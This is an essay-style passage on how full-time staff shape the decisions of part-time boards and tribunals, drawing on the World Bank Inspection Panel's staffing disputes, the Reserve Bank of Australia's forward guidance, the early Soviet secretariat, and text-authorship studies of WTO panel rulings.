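The written reasons for a decision can affect later cases as well as the one the members voted on. Suppose the members approve the pump with a warning label. In drafting the reasons, the engineer can write that the alarm fault is minor, or that it is minor where a nurse checks the pump every hour. Both wordings fit the vote of seven to zero, and the company gets the same licence. A year later another company applies to sell a pump with the same fault for use at home. The first wording supports approval and the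 second counts against it, though the members never discussed nurses. To notice this when reading the draft, a member would have to anticipate a case like the second one.

The Australian review gives an example. In March 2020 the Bank's board said it would not raise interest rates until it was confident that inflation "will be sustainably" within the target. From November its statements required "actual inflation" to be within the target, so a forecast was no longer enough. The board had discussed this change, but the review panel found no evidence in the papers that anyone had spelled out the greater risk of inflation overshooting the target. The statements also included a date. The Governor had said in an October speech that he did not expect a rise for at least three years, and the board papers before that speech had not presented the date as a policy decision.

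Inflation picked up in 2021, and the Bank was slow to respond. The panel thought the earlier promises may have contributed to the delay, since a higher inflation forecast might have forced the Bank to revise them. The panel recommended that the board treat such guidance as a separate policy decision, and that members approve the statement after each meeting.

The episode is good evidence that wording can constrain a board, but poor evidence that staff impose the constraint. The chair introduced the date, and the members saw the statements month after month and could have objected. Central banks also publish such guidance to influence expectations, so the wording's effects are unsurprising, whereas a device board's reasons matter later only if someone relies on them.

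Whether drafting amounts to deciding depends mostly on how the text is used afterwards. The drafter has little power beyond the case if nobody looks at old reasons, but much more if they become precedent, and researchers have searched World Trade Organization rulings for signs of who wrote them. Members can take back some of that power by voting on the reasons as well as the result, or by asking for two versions of the key sentence. This takes time, and the seven members gave the drafting to the engineer because it is hard to write a paragraph as a group.

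Readers of minutes also can't always tell whose view the words express. In the Reserve Bank of Australia's minutes of February 2026, one passage treated the rise in inflation as a sign that interest rates were no longer holding back demand, while another attributed most of the rise to less persistent causes. ActionForex's *RBA Minutes* (2026) suggested that the inconsistency was either a rare drafting oversight or the result of a difference of opinion among the staff, and possibly among members too.

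## Who appoints, pays and supervises the staff

The device board's engineer picks the facts, names the options and writes the reasons. When she writes, she will probably have in mind whoever decides whether to promote her, whether her unit can hire a second engineer and whether she keeps her job.

### Four employers

The pure cases below show where the pressure on staff comes from, though on real boards several parties often share these powers.

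| Who hires the staff | Who promotes and dismisses them | Who controls the budget | Whose displeasure they have reason to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The members | The members, usually through the chair | The members, within a total that the appointing authority sets | The present chair, and perhaps the next one |
| A permanent head of staff | The head | The head, who drafts and defends it | The head |
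| The appointing authority | Officials at the ministry or assembly | The same officials | Those officials |
| The overseen party | Its managers | Its managers | The people whose work the board judges |

Rotation weakens members' control over staff even when members do the hiring, the arrangement that seems to give them the most control. Suppose the device board elects a new chair every year and the engineer stays for ten. Ten different people appraise her, and none of them can promise her anything beyond the next year. Members can still replace her with someone who agrees with them. They would then have obedient staff, but the briefing papers would repeat their own opinions and they would lose her knowledge of old cases.

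Under a permanent head, the same person writes all ten of the engineer's appraisals, and the engineer and her colleagues soon learn that person's views on alarms. This makes the staff's work more consistent, but it also makes it easier for fifty briefing papers to be biased in the same direction, as staff capture requires. The members' control over the staff then depends largely on whether they can replace the head.

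If the appointing authority employs the staff, the engineer may be on loan from the health ministry and hope to return there as head of a department. Her papers may come to reflect what the ministry wants, just as an engineer who hopes to work for the pump maker may go easy on its pumps. A witness in the Canadian parliament warned that whoever staffs a secretariat can choose people who will produce the results it wants (openparliament.ca). The witness did not claim that anyone had done this, but thought that the opportunity alone damaged a body's credibility. Single terms are meant to free members from the appointing authority, but the engineer still depends on it for her next posting.

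Large organisations often employ the staff who oversee them, though it would be odd for a pump maker to lend its engineers to the device board. An internal watchdog's investigators are on the same payroll as the people they investigate. Separate reporting lines help, as do rules on where the investigators may work next. The World Bank has argued over such rules for years.

### How staff gain a hold over members

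Staff can also influence who is appointed to the board. The appointing authority rarely knows the field, so it may ask the head of staff for names. Suppose ten people could fill a vacant seat on the device board and four of them would question the staff's work. A shortlist of three drawn at random would include at least one of the four in five cases out of six. The head of staff can write a shortlist that includes none of them, and the minister can then choose freely, but only among people who wouldn't question the staff's work. This is the same power that an agenda setter has over alarm standards.

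A new member's induction comes next. Staff choose which old cases she reads, who explains them and which ones they call mistakes.

Staff who approve members' fees can affect how thoroughly members read, even if nobody has a bad motive. For example, a member paid by the day might claim four days for reading the infusion pump file. If an administrator with a tight budget approves only two, the member may read less of the next file. At the World Trade Organization, staff approve the fees of the panelists who judge trade disputes.

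Reappointment is the most obvious way for staff to influence board members. If terms are renewable, the ministry will probably ask the head of staff how a member has performed, and an answer of "slow and difficult" may end her time on the board. A single non-renewable term removes this threat, but staff can still influence members through the shortlist, the induction and the fees.

### The circular flow of power

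The early Soviet Communist Party's secretariat helped choose the people who chose the party's leadership. Before the Bolsheviks took power in November 1917, the Central Committee's secretaries handled paperwork and letters to the regions, work that Archontology's *USSR* calls "purely technical". In March 1919 a party congress empowered the Central Committee to form a Secretariat. *The Secretariat and the Local Organizations in the Russian Communist Party, 1921-1923* (Daniels, 2019) dates the development of the party's organisational machinery to the years just after the civil war.

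*Party Congresses and Conferences* describes the result under Stalin as a "circular flow of power". The centre in effect appointed local officials, who handpicked the delegates to the national congress, which then endorsed the central leadership. The congress did not elect the Secretariat directly. According to Archontology, it elected the Central Committee, and although the congress was formally the party's supreme organ, its power was limited to official approval. Congresses had seen lively debate before 1917 and for a few years afterwards under much the same formal procedure, so the control came through appointments.

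An oversight board only partly resembles Stalin's party. The device board's engineer doesn't appoint the minister, or the voters who put the minister in office, so the chain of appointments doesn't form a full circle as the party's did. The engineer is also an employee without a vote, whereas Stalin was a political leader who sat in the party's highest bodies. Most part-time members have another job to go back to, so they are less dependent than the delegates, who relied on the party for their careers and later for their lives. The closest equivalent on a board is a shortlist written by staff. If ministers always choose from it, members owe their seats partly to the people they supervise.

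### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as dams. In 1993 it created the Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people who say a project harmed them because the Bank broke its own policies. The Panel's three members judge the Bank's management (the President and the staff under him) and report to the Executive Directors, the board through which member countries govern the Bank. The Executive Directors also approve the projects, so they have some involvement in the cases.

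The Panel's members have strong protection. The rules adopted in March 2025 keep the single five-year term and allow only the Executive Directors to remove a member, and only for cause (World Bank, 2025). Anyone who has worked for the World Bank Group must wait two years before joining the Panel, and members can never work for the Group afterwards. The members elect a chair for a year, who works full-time. The others work full-time only when the workload justifies it.

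Management still has some influence over who becomes a member, because the President nominates candidates to the Executive Directors and recommends the level of full-time pay. In 2017 civil society groups asked for independent outsiders on the committee that selects members (Bretton Woods Project, *Civil society calls for greater independence of Inspection Panel*, 2017). Accountability Counsel's *Letter re Panel Member Selection* (2017) noted that the Group's private-sector lending arm used a nominating committee made up entirely of outsiders.

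The staff had much weaker protection. Under the original rules, the President assigned one of the Bank's own staff to be the Panel's executive secretary. The first, Eduardo Abbott, had been a senior lawyer at the Bank. He held the post for thirteen years, from 1994 to 2007 according to the World Bank's *External Review Panel*, while a Panel member could serve only five.

### The dispute of 2014

In early 2014 the three sitting members proposed changing the terms of the executive secretary's job. The secretary would serve five years, extendable to seven, and could come from the Bank's management and return there immediately afterwards. Seven former members, five of whom had served in the 1990s, objected in *Former Panel Member Letter to Panel* (Ayensu, Bissell, Brown Weiss and colleagues, 2014). They asked how staff could question Bank employees about a failed project if those staff might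 soon have to ask the same people for a job.

They also argued that because members leave after five years, members "must look to the institutional memory" of the secretariat, which also helps them find their way around the Bank's policies and get to know the Executive Directors. A secretary who rotated too would be less able to help them.

The sitting members replied two days later that the staff had been given too much authority. According to the Inspection Panel's *Panel Response Letter* (2014), the secretary's job description included "setting the strategic directions", conducting relations with the Executive Directors and senior management, and acting as the Panel's permanent representative to the outside world. The members thought these functions belonged to them. They wanted the secretariat to support and advise, as its founders had intended, and thought it was beneficial to change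 its head occasionally.

They had considered a cooling-off period between leaving the Panel and taking another job at the Bank, but rejected it because good candidates might not apply if it meant a two-year break in their careers. They also wanted a secretary who knew the Bank's operations well, and hoped to engage its management more constructively so that complaints led to real changes. They denied that the Panel's independence was at risk, since the members made the decisions and were the ones who had to be independent.

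That last argument is the weakest. A member with lifelong protection from the Bank still relies on the secretary for facts, and that protection does not stop the secretary from leaving some out if she is thinking about her next job at the Bank. The complaint about the job description is much stronger. Members rarely state in writing that their staff formally hold the members' own functions, and two of the three had been on the Panel for about two years or less.

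The former members' trust in the secretariat is harder to interpret. They had the experience to judge it, but they had also learned the work from it, and they would have praised it just the same if its staff had shaped their judgement for years. Neither letter cites a case in which the secretary steered an investigation or was lenient with management. The former members wrote that rotation had "fatally flawed" the work of similar bodies at regional development banks, but they didn't name a bank or a decision.

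Rules at other institutions show that the Panel could have chosen differently. *Panel Letter* (Vandevoort, Fields and colleagues, 2014), which 41 civil society groups sent to the sitting members in February, compared several banks. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development required its complaints officer to spend two years away from the bank before the appointment and three years away after it. The African Development Bank required five years before and three years after each five-year term. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which handles complaints about the World Bank Group's private-sector projects, barred its senior staff for two years from jobs in the parts of the Group they investigated, and barred its head from jobs anywhere in the Group for life.

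Vandevoort and colleagues also quoted a 2011 external review that recommended barring the Panel's secretary from joining or rejoining the Bank's staff immediately after leaving the post, so the gap in the rules predated the 2014 proposal. Until then, the job description had at least said that the post should preferably be the holder's last at the Bank.

Accountability Counsel's *2014 Inspection Panel Secretariat Crisis*, a critic's account, reports that the Executive Directors approved the change that same month. The Bank's President cited the 2011 review in rejecting the former members' objections, although the review's recommendation supported those objections.

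Watanabe (2014), the Panel's chair, announced that Dilek Barlas, the deputy executive secretary, would take over the job in July. She was not quite the outsider from management whom critics had feared, but she was not independent of the Bank either. She had joined it as a lawyer in 1992 and won the post in a competition open to the whole Bank. Her listed duties included supporting the members, managing the secretariat and maintaining relations with the Executive Directors and senior management. The members had said in January that handling those relations was their own function, so the practical change may have been smaller than either side expected.

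### A separate head of staff, 2020 to 2025

In September 2020 the Executive Directors placed the Panel in a new body, the Accountability Mechanism, alongside a Dispute Resolution Service that helps communities and borrowing governments reach a settlement. The World Bank (2020) said this concluded a three-year review meant to strengthen accountability. According to the Inspection Panel (2020), the Mechanism had its own secretary, whose duties included managing the Mechanism's work programme, budget and staffing. The Panel's members still reported directly to the Executive Directors, and the Panel welcomed the changes.

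Under the World Bank's 2020 resolution, the President nominated the secretary, but only the Executive Directors could appoint or remove her. This made her far less dependent on management than the executive secretary had been in 2014. It also meant the Panel's members could not dismiss the person who ran the office they worked in. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's new Accountability Mechanism* (2021) reported concerns that the structure might erode the Panel's independence.

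The first secretary, Orsolya Székely, started in July 2021. Ten months later she and the Panel's chair had a written agreement on who controlled what, the World Bank's *Internal Protocols* (2022):

| Matter | The Panel's chair | The Mechanism's secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | States the Panel's needs and decides how to spend its share | Presents the budget to the Executive Directors' committee with the chair present, and administers the money |
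| Hiring for the Panel | Drafts the job description, picks the selection committee and has the deciding vote | Comments on the job description and processes the appointment |
| Investigations | Sets the staff's work | Has no say |
| Appraisal | Writes it | Settles the rating jointly with the chair |
| Transfers | Must consent | Cannot move the Panel's staff alone |
| Records | Decides who may open the Panel's files | Runs the filing system |

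Formally, the members chose the staff and directed their work, and the secretary could not veto the Panel's spending. But an investigator's rating needed the secretary's agreement, and ratings had to balance across the whole Mechanism, so the chair could not simply reward the Panel's own staff. Investigators therefore had reason to care about the secretary's opinion, even though the secretary was supposed to have no influence on investigations. The protocols also provided for a press officer, shared across the Mechanism, to edit the Panel's reports, although the Panel managed that part of her work.

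Settling these matters took ten pages, which suggests that the 2020 rules had left much open. In 2024 the Executive Directors appointed three outside reviewers. One of them, Abbott, knew the secretariat from running it for thirteen years, and so was not a complete outsider. The World Bank's *Stakeholder Feedback on the Independent External Review Team (ERT)’s Draft Report* (2024) stresses that the Bank had not endorsed the reviewers' draft. According to Bank Information Center's *Civil Society Provides Feedback on the External Review of the World Bank* (2024), the draft set out options for clarifying the structure and dealing with conflicts of interest. The Center, a civil society group, thought that unclear roles had weakened the whole Mechanism.

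In January 2025 the Executive Directors abolished the secretary's post and made the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service parallel units. The Panel's chair and the head of the Service now jointly supervise a new executive secretary, who works for both units. The aims, according to the Inspection Panel's *World Bank Board Approves Changes to the Structure of the Accountability Mechanism* (2025), were greater independence and efficiency. Accountability Counsel welcomed the changes in *World Bank Announces Changes to its Accountability System* (2025).

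The resolution of March 2025 limits the executive secretary to "secretarial, administrative, and coordination functions", a much narrower role than setting strategic directions. Its lifetime ban on jobs at the Bank covers the Panel's members and the head of the Service but not the executive secretary, whose duties and qualifications the resolution leaves to separate terms of reference. The weakness that the 2011 review identified may therefore remain, but it matters less if the secretary does only administrative work in practice.

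This arrangement may not last. In June 2026 the Group's boards decided to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into one body under a Vice President/Director General. Seventeen months earlier, the Bank had abolished the position of a single head for two units. The World Bank (2026) expects the merger to make complaints simpler and the system more coherent, and promises that the new body will report to the boards and operate independently of management. The existing bodies continue to operate in the meantime.

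The boards voted on merging the World Bank's accountability mechanisms before anyone had written the detailed policy, so it is unsettled who will supervise the investigators. In Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the law professor Danny Bradlow argues that the unit investigating compliance can be independent only if the board appoints it, it reports only to the board, and management has no say in its operations. The article also says that existing staff, who knew the work best, had too small a role in designing the merger. That is a fair point about expertise, but staff who design their own supervision have an obvious interest in the result.

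### Should members be able to dismiss the staff?

Suppose a government wants cheap pumps quickly and appoints four of the device board's seven members because they will approve anything. If the four can dismiss the engineer, she has a reason to leave out the alarm data, and the other three members may never see it. If they can't, she can report that the alarm fails when the battery is low. The four still win the vote, but they know about the fault, their three colleagues can object, and a court or a newspaper may later find her paper in the file.

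Protecting staff from dismissal by members also helps if the members are too close to the pump maker. This is the best argument for that protection. It justifies letting staff report safely, but not letting them decide, for instance by leaving approval off the list of options to stop the four from choosing it.

The obvious objection is that nobody then supervises the staff. An engineer who cannot lose her job can misread test data for eight years, or pursue her own view of alarms, while successive chairs leave before noticing a pattern. The sitting Panel members' complaint in 2014 supports this objection. If members cannot change a job description that gives their functions to staff, staff can keep those functions indefinitely.

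Members need not hold every supervisory power, however. They can assign the work, demand a further test, reject a draft and write an appraisal, while someone else decides on dismissal and requires a reason for it. The 2022 protocols divided the powers roughly in this way. That gave staff two supervisors, which can leave them unsure whom to please or let them use one against the other.

The protection also depends on who must consent to the dismissal. Requiring the appointing authority's consent protects the engineer from members who serve the pump maker, but not from members who serve the authority, since the authority would want her gone too. To be protected from those members, she would need an outside body, such as an employment tribunal, to rule on the dismissal.

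The CAO may be an example of this problem. Its Director General, Janine Ferretti, resigned in June 2026. Bank Information Center's *Statement on WBG Boards Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) attributes her resignation to the boards' "illegitimate interference" with the CAO's findings of noncompliance, and praises her integrity. Bank Information Center is a campaigning group, and the boards may have had defensible reasons for disagreeing with the findings. If the group is right, Ferretti's independence from management did not help, because the pressure came from the boards, which sit above both management and the CAO. The CAO's 2013 guidelines banned its head from ever returning to the Group. Such a ban leaves someone in her position with less to lose by resigning, but it doesn't keep her findings in force after she leaves.

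## Who writes the rulings of the World Trade Organization

Former members of the World Bank's Inspection Panel disagreed with sitting members about how much its staff controlled, and neither side measured it. Joost Pauwelyn, a professor of international law in Geneva, and Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at McGill University, have tried to measure at least who writes the decisions at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

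When one government accuses another of breaking WTO rules, three panelists hear the case. They serve part-time and for that case only, and many are current or former trade diplomats. Until about the end of 2019, either side could appeal to the Appellate Body. Its members also worked part-time, for four-year terms that governments could renew once, and three of them heard each appeal. A panel or Appellate Body report takes effect unless every government in the WTO, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

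The staff are salaried and work full-time in Geneva. The Legal Affairs Division advises most panels. The Rules Division advises panels on trade remedies, such as the extra duties a country may charge on imports sold too cheaply. The Appellate Body had its own secretariat. The Director-General, who heads the WTO, appoints the staff of all three. Anywhere from four to more than ten of them work on a case.

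### Why governments added lawyers

Before 1995, governments settled trade disputes under a treaty called the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its panels consisted mostly of diplomats, and it had no legal office until the 1980s. Pauwelyn and Pelc, in *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity* (2022), describe how that changed. In 1976 one group of panelists ruled against an American tax subsidy and then reached a similar conclusion about the tax systems of France, Belgium and the Netherlands. The trade law scholar Robert Hudec saw this as a failed attempt to balance one wrong against another, and the cases took five years to settle. In 1981 a panel made obvious legal errors in a ruling on Spain's treatment of imported soybean oil. Even Spain, which had won, worried about the reasoning. The governments rejected the report by consensus, the only time they did so because of legal errors.

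In 1982, governments gave the GATT's secretariat the job of assisting panels on legal, historical and procedural matters, and a small legal office followed. Governments could have replaced the diplomats on the panels with professional judges, but Pauwelyn and Pelc think they wanted panelists who would be sensitive to their political interests, with lawyers beside them to prevent gross mistakes. Frieder Roessler, the office's first director, recalled that its lawyers could not always persuade the panelists. Over time, he wrote, the panelists accepted the lawyers "first as unavoidable, then as useful, and, finally, as indispensable".

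The United States used trade remedies often and cared a great deal about how panels judged them. Shortly before the WTO opened, it pressed for a separate Rules Division, against the wishes of the secretariat's staff.

Pauwelyn and Pelc, in *Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?* (2022), give these staff numbers, which count only permanent positions in 2018:

| Office | 1980s | End of 1999 | End of 2018 |
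|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Affairs Division | 3 | 15 | 34 |
| Rules Division | did not exist | 13 | 31 |
| Appellate Body Secretariat | did not exist | 9 | 25 |
| Total | 3 | 37 | 90 |

These offices' share of the WTO's staff doubled from 7 per cent in 1999 to 14 per cent in 2018, while governments filed 30 new disputes in 1999, 17 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Each case therefore had more staff, but still only three panelists. Cases may have needed more staff because they had become more complex, and the backlog had grown from a monthly average of 25 pending cases in 2000 to 42 in 2018. A larger office can also mean only that more people do the research.

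### Eight tasks

From working procedures, written testimony and conversations with staff and adjudicators, Pauwelyn and Pelc drew up a list of what the staff do:

1. They propose panelists. The two sides have to agree on the names, but in more than two thirds of disputes they don't, and the Director-General then appoints the panel in consultation with senior staff lawyers.
2. They approve fees. A guideline allows each panelist 34.5 days for an entire case, and a division's director must approve any extra days.
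3. They guide the timetable and procedures. Until recently panels did not publish most of the procedures they had worked out over the years, so a new panelist had to learn them from the staff.
4. They write an "issues paper", the WTO's version of a briefing paper. It summarises the facts and arguments, names the questions the panel has to decide, and cites the treaty rules and earlier rulings that the staff consider relevant. Panelists get it before they first meet to discuss the case, and the two sides never see it.
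5. They draft the questions that panelists ask at hearings, though panelists can add their own.
6. They give expert advice on matters outside the law, such as statistics.
7. They attend the hearings and take an active part in the confidential deliberations, which usually begin with their presentation of the issues paper.
8. They write the first draft of the report. The WTO's information note for new panelists mentions only the "review" of drafts, and allows three to five days for it. Reports commonly run to hundreds of pages.

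Appellate Body staff did much the same but had no formal role in choosing members. Their director did sit in on the selection committee's hearings and approved the days members claimed.

Pauwelyn and Pelc think a panelist who hopes for another appointment, or for payment for extra days, has a reason not to annoy the staff. Marceau and Venkataraman (2022), in *Unmasking the Phantom of the Opera*, reply that the two sides in a dispute take part in every step of the selection and may choose a panel without the secretariat's help. They consider the approval of fees clerical, since governments set the rates and the budget. Marceau was one of the WTO lawyers assigned to disputes, so she knows the work well, but she is also defending her former colleagues and herself.

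Both descriptions can be true, because governments set the daily fee and a staff director decides whether a panelist is paid for an extra day. Nobody in this exchange cites a panelist who changed a ruling for a fee. The fee is 900 Swiss francs a day, or 300 for government employees, so few people can be serving for the money.

There is better evidence that the staff's expert advice has affected a case. When several countries challenged Australia's rules on plain tobacco packaging, the panel attached an appendix of more than 150 pages with technical objections to the complainants' evidence. Australia had not raised those objections, and the complainants had no chance to answer them. Honduras protested that the panel had relied on a "ghost expert", apparently from the secretariat. In its last report, the Appellate Body found that the panel had violated due process.

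Panels also find it hard to work without the staff. A panel that took up a dispute over Indonesian biodiesel in November 2015 announced the following April that it would not finish until mid-2017. The only reason it gave was a shortage of experienced lawyers in the secretariat. Marceau and Venkataraman report that in several disputes the secretariat has suggested that panels go ahead without staff, but that governments chose to wait each time.

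### Testing who wrote the reports

In 2005 a WTO panel circulated a report that repeated, almost word for word and without citing it, what another panel had said on the same question two weeks earlier. The panelists were different people, and the second panel had probably finished drafting before the first report became public. Pauwelyn and Pelc conclude that staff most likely copied the text from one report to the other.

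One copied passage doesn't show how panels usually work, so Pauwelyn and Pelc looked for traces of authorship in many reports. They needed to know which staff had worked on each case, but the WTO stopped publishing the names after a dispute over cigarettes in the Dominican Republic, so their staff data cover only 1995 to 2005. They used only the legal reasoning from each panel report, leaving out the facts and the two sides' arguments.

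Pauwelyn and Pelc first tested whether reports resemble each other more when the same people worked on them. They measured resemblance with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides what two texts have in common by everything that occurs in either. If two reports each used 3,000 different words and shared 1,000 of them, the score would be 1,000 divided by 5,000, or 0.2. After excluding near-identical reports from the same dispute, they compared 5,146 pairs and estimated how the score changed with each panelist or staff member two reports shared.

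| | Effect of one shared panelist | Effect of one shared staff member |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Controls for the trade agreements in dispute | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus shared complainant and respondent | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Converted from a logistic scale, the estimates without controls imply a score of about 0.058 for two reports with nobody in common, 0.068 if they share a panelist and 0.093 if they share a staff member. Most reports have little text in common in all three cases.

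The controls matter because a lawyer who specialises in anti-dumping cases will work on similar reports anyway. Once Pauwelyn and Pelc controlled for the agreements in dispute, they could no longer distinguish the effect of shared panelists from zero, though the margin of error allows for an effect of up to about 0.23. The effect of shared staff lies between roughly 0.25 and 0.51. The staff result also held when they controlled for the passage of time and for the number of panelists the Director-General had appointed.

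This test cannot separate a lawyer's own prose from standard paragraphs she pastes into each report. Pauwelyn and Pelc therefore also tested authorship without comparing reports with one another. They collected academic articles that panelists and staff had written alone, at least two for each person, and removed technical trade terms. Software then compared each panel report with these samples many times and counted how often each candidate's writing came closest. Candidates' scores ranged from 0 to 1, and scores within a band between those extremes were inconclusive.

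They had enough articles for 23 disputes and ran the test on each in four versions, using single words, pairs of words, strings of three characters and strings of four characters. Common words and short strings are useful because writers use them by habit, whatever the subject. The four versions produced 69 definite attributions, 62 (90 per cent) to staff and seven to panelists.

The 69 are test results, although Pauwelyn and Pelc at one point call them "panel reports", and one dispute can account for several of them. Since all four versions analyse the same text, their agreement on a dispute is weaker evidence than four separate disputes would be. All seven attributions to panelists came from the versions that used words. The version that used three-character strings gave no confident result for six disputes, which would leave 17 attributed to the staff and none to the panelists.

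Pauwelyn and Pelc checked for false alarms by testing candidates against reports from cases they had not worked on. In 1,248 such tests, the software named the wrong person 1.4 per cent of the time. This low error rate makes it less likely that the reports resemble staff articles only because everyone at the WTO writes in the same style. In half of those errors, it named Petros Mavroidis, who had helped write the WTO's digest of its own case law, so his phrasing may appear in other people's reports. The check could not show how often the software misses a true author, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the reports.

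The sample was not random either. It included a dispute only if the chair and the lead staff lawyer had both published enough. This excluded chairs who were diplomats and never wrote articles, and they are probably the panelists who leave most of the drafting to others. On the other hand, a panelist other than the chair who had published nothing could not be identified as the author even if he had written the report.

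The staff's authorship scores tended to be higher, and the panelists' lower, in disputes where another government had declared an interest in the effect on the system as a whole. Later rulings also cited reports with high staff scores somewhat more often. Pauwelyn and Pelc warn that the sample is small and don't claim that staff drafting caused the citations. Important cases may attract both more staff work and more citations. But if the pattern is real, the staff do more of the writing in the rulings that most influence later panels.

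They expect that the staff have written more since 2005, as case law has grown. That is plausible, but nobody can repeat the test on later reports without the names.

### The Appellate Body after 1995

Staff lawyers from the GATT years already knew the work when the WTO's first panels met. The Appellate Body's members and staff were all new to the job in 1995, so it is possible to see whether members came to depend on staff over time.

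According to insiders' accounts cited by Pauwelyn and Pelc, members of the Appellate Body at first did most of the drafting themselves. They relied less on issues papers and spent long days in Geneva working on reports. When they deliberated, the staff sat behind the table. Soon members were asking for issues papers, handing over the drafting and spending fewer days in Geneva, and the staff moved up to the table. Members came and went, while some senior staff had been there from the beginning. Pauwelyn and Pelc judge that members ended up at as much of a disadvantage to their staff as panelists were, even though panelists serve for one case and members could stay for eight years.

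Factors other than turnover may also have led the members to rely on the staff. The members had to decide appeals within 90 days, which Pauwelyn and Pelc name as one reason they turned to the staff. The deadline and the part-time work existed from the start, so neither explains a change on its own, but 90 days would become a tighter limit as appeals grew more complex. The number of appeals did not rise. The Appellate Body issued ten reports in 1999 and nine in 2018, but its staff grew from 9 to 25 in that time, which made it easier to hand work over. Case law would also have piled up without turnover, although members who stayed would have known more of it.

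Nobody has tested these accounts against the texts of the reports. Pauwelyn and Pelc analysed only one Appellate Body text, an anonymous dissent from 2019 in a case China brought against the United States. They attributed it to the American member, Thomas Graham. They compared it only with the writing of the three members who heard the case, so the result does not show whether a staff lawyer helped.

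Critics also dispute that the members knew so little law. Pauwelyn and Pelc describe them as more often former trade negotiators than legal professionals. Marceau and Venkataraman count at least 22 of the 27 members with a law degree or a legal background. Both descriptions can be true, since a trade negotiator may well have a law degree, but a member with legal training is better able to catch a questionable paragraph in a draft.

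### Objections to the studies

The main objection to the text study is that it identifies who wrote a ruling, but the writer may only be recording what others decided. *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, a reply in the *European Journal of International Law*, points out that an analysis of style does not reveal whose ideas a ruling contains or what panelists and staff said to each other beforehand.

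Pauwelyn and Pelc accept that panelists may give instructions and revise the draft, and that they must approve it. But they argue that the wording itself matters at the WTO, because later panels usually follow earlier reports. For instance, the treaty on subsidies applies to any "public body". One ruling explained this term using the phrase "governmental functions", which isn't in the treaty, and later panels then had to interpret that phrase too.

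This is a good reason to care who writes the reports, but it doesn't answer the objection. Under the counterfactual test, staff capture requires that informed panelists would have decided differently, and neither the similarity scores nor the authorship scores show whether they would have. If the panelists in all 23 disputes had told the staff exactly what to write, the software would have produced the same result. The study shows that staff had the opportunity to shape rulings. Finding out whether they used it would require comparing issues papers and first drafts with what panelists thought before reading them, and the WTO keeps those documents confidential.

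The critics also say that panelists control the staff. According to Marceau and Venkataraman, staff lawyers must carry out a panel's instructions even if they disagree, and their performance reviews include feedback from panelists and Appellate Body members. Pauwelyn and Pelc describe much weaker control. They quote Joseph Weiler, a law professor and former panelist, who wrote in 2001 that nobody officially asks panelists to report on the lawyer who assisted them. The practice may have changed since then. Neither side claims that panelists can dismiss a staff member or have one replaced.

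Pieter Jan Kuijper, a former director of the Legal Affairs Division, responded to a 2019 draft of the research in *Some Remarks on “Who writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?”*. He thought insiders already knew that staff wrote large parts of the reports, but he was glad of the confirmation. He objected to the idea that staff lawyers mechanically repeat old rulings. If they did, he argued, panels in anti-dumping cases could not have disagreed with the Appellate Body for so long about "zeroing", a disputed method of calculating how far a product has been sold below its normal price. The example does show that the staff had no single view to impose, but different offices advised the panels and the Appellate Body, so each office may have held to its own view.

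Kuijper blamed governments for most of the imbalance, because they chose panelists and Appellate Body members who lacked the time or ability to direct a strong staff, and paid them too little. He wanted Appellate Body members to work full-time for a serious salary and panelists to be paid better. Pauwelyn and Pelc doubt that governments would tolerate professional panelists, because diplomats are on the panels to keep the process responsive to governments. As a compromise, they suggest that a professional chair sit with two panelists like those who serve now.

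### Did governments want this?

The WTO is an unusual case because governments created the legal staff to restrain panelists. If the minister who appoints the device board had hired the engineer to stop its members from making technical blunders, and had told them so, the engineer's influence would look more like an assigned duty than like capture. Marceau and Venkataraman defend the staff's work on these grounds, as a balance that governments chose between diplomacy and consistent law. Governments would rather wait for staff than proceed without them, which supports this view.

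Pauwelyn and Pelc agree about the origin but think the staff's role has grown beyond it. In their account, governments appointed the staff to watch the adjudicators but had nobody watch the staff, because that seemed unnecessary when the office consisted of three new lawyers. They also quote Alan Wolff, later a deputy head of the WTO, who told the United States Senate in May 1995 that he feared a "powerful, ensconced staff" because the WTO's advisers might stay from year to year while panelists served only occasionally.

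Wolff's warning is evidence that the result could have been anticipated. The largest government in the system heard it within months of the WTO's opening and left the arrangement in place. Thomas (2022), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc*, reports a similar argument from the law professor Kathleen Claussen, who thinks the founders of such secretariats may have meant them to work this way without putting it in writing.

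However, governments can approve of the staff's role without knowing how large it is. Pauwelyn and Pelc call that role an "open secret" in Geneva that surprises even scholars of trade. Trade diplomats there probably know that the staff write the drafts, but a minister at home who must defend an unpopular ruling as the work of three independent judges may not. Changing the arrangement would also be difficult, because WTO governments usually act by consensus and a single government that likes the present system could block a change.

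### Other international courts

Pauwelyn and Pelc argue that the WTO's staff have more influence than the staff of any comparable court for disputes between states. Staff at other courts also write drafts, but Pauwelyn and Pelc base their claim on the combination of the WTO staff's tasks, the gap in expertise between the staff and the people they assist, and the staff's hold over those people.

| Body | Terms | Working time | Who controls the staff | Staff's say over adjudicators' posts and pay |
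|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panels | One case | Part-time | The Director-General and division directors | Propose panelists, approve extra days |
| WTO Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | Part-time | Its director, whom the Director-General appointed | No formal say over posts, approved days worked |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Six years, renewable once | Part-time | A secretary whom the judges appoint and can remove | None over elections, and none like the WTO's over pay |
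| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable without limit | Full-time | The judges | None over posts, little or none over pay |

The Inter-American Court in Costa Rica is the most useful comparison, because its seven judges also work part-time and fly in for sessions of two to three weeks. González Domínguez, in *The Role of the Secretariat in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2022), describes a permanent staff of about 73 who prepare background papers, suggest questions for hearings, draft judgments and attend most deliberations. The judges can re-elect the secretary every five years without limit, so he may outlast all of them.

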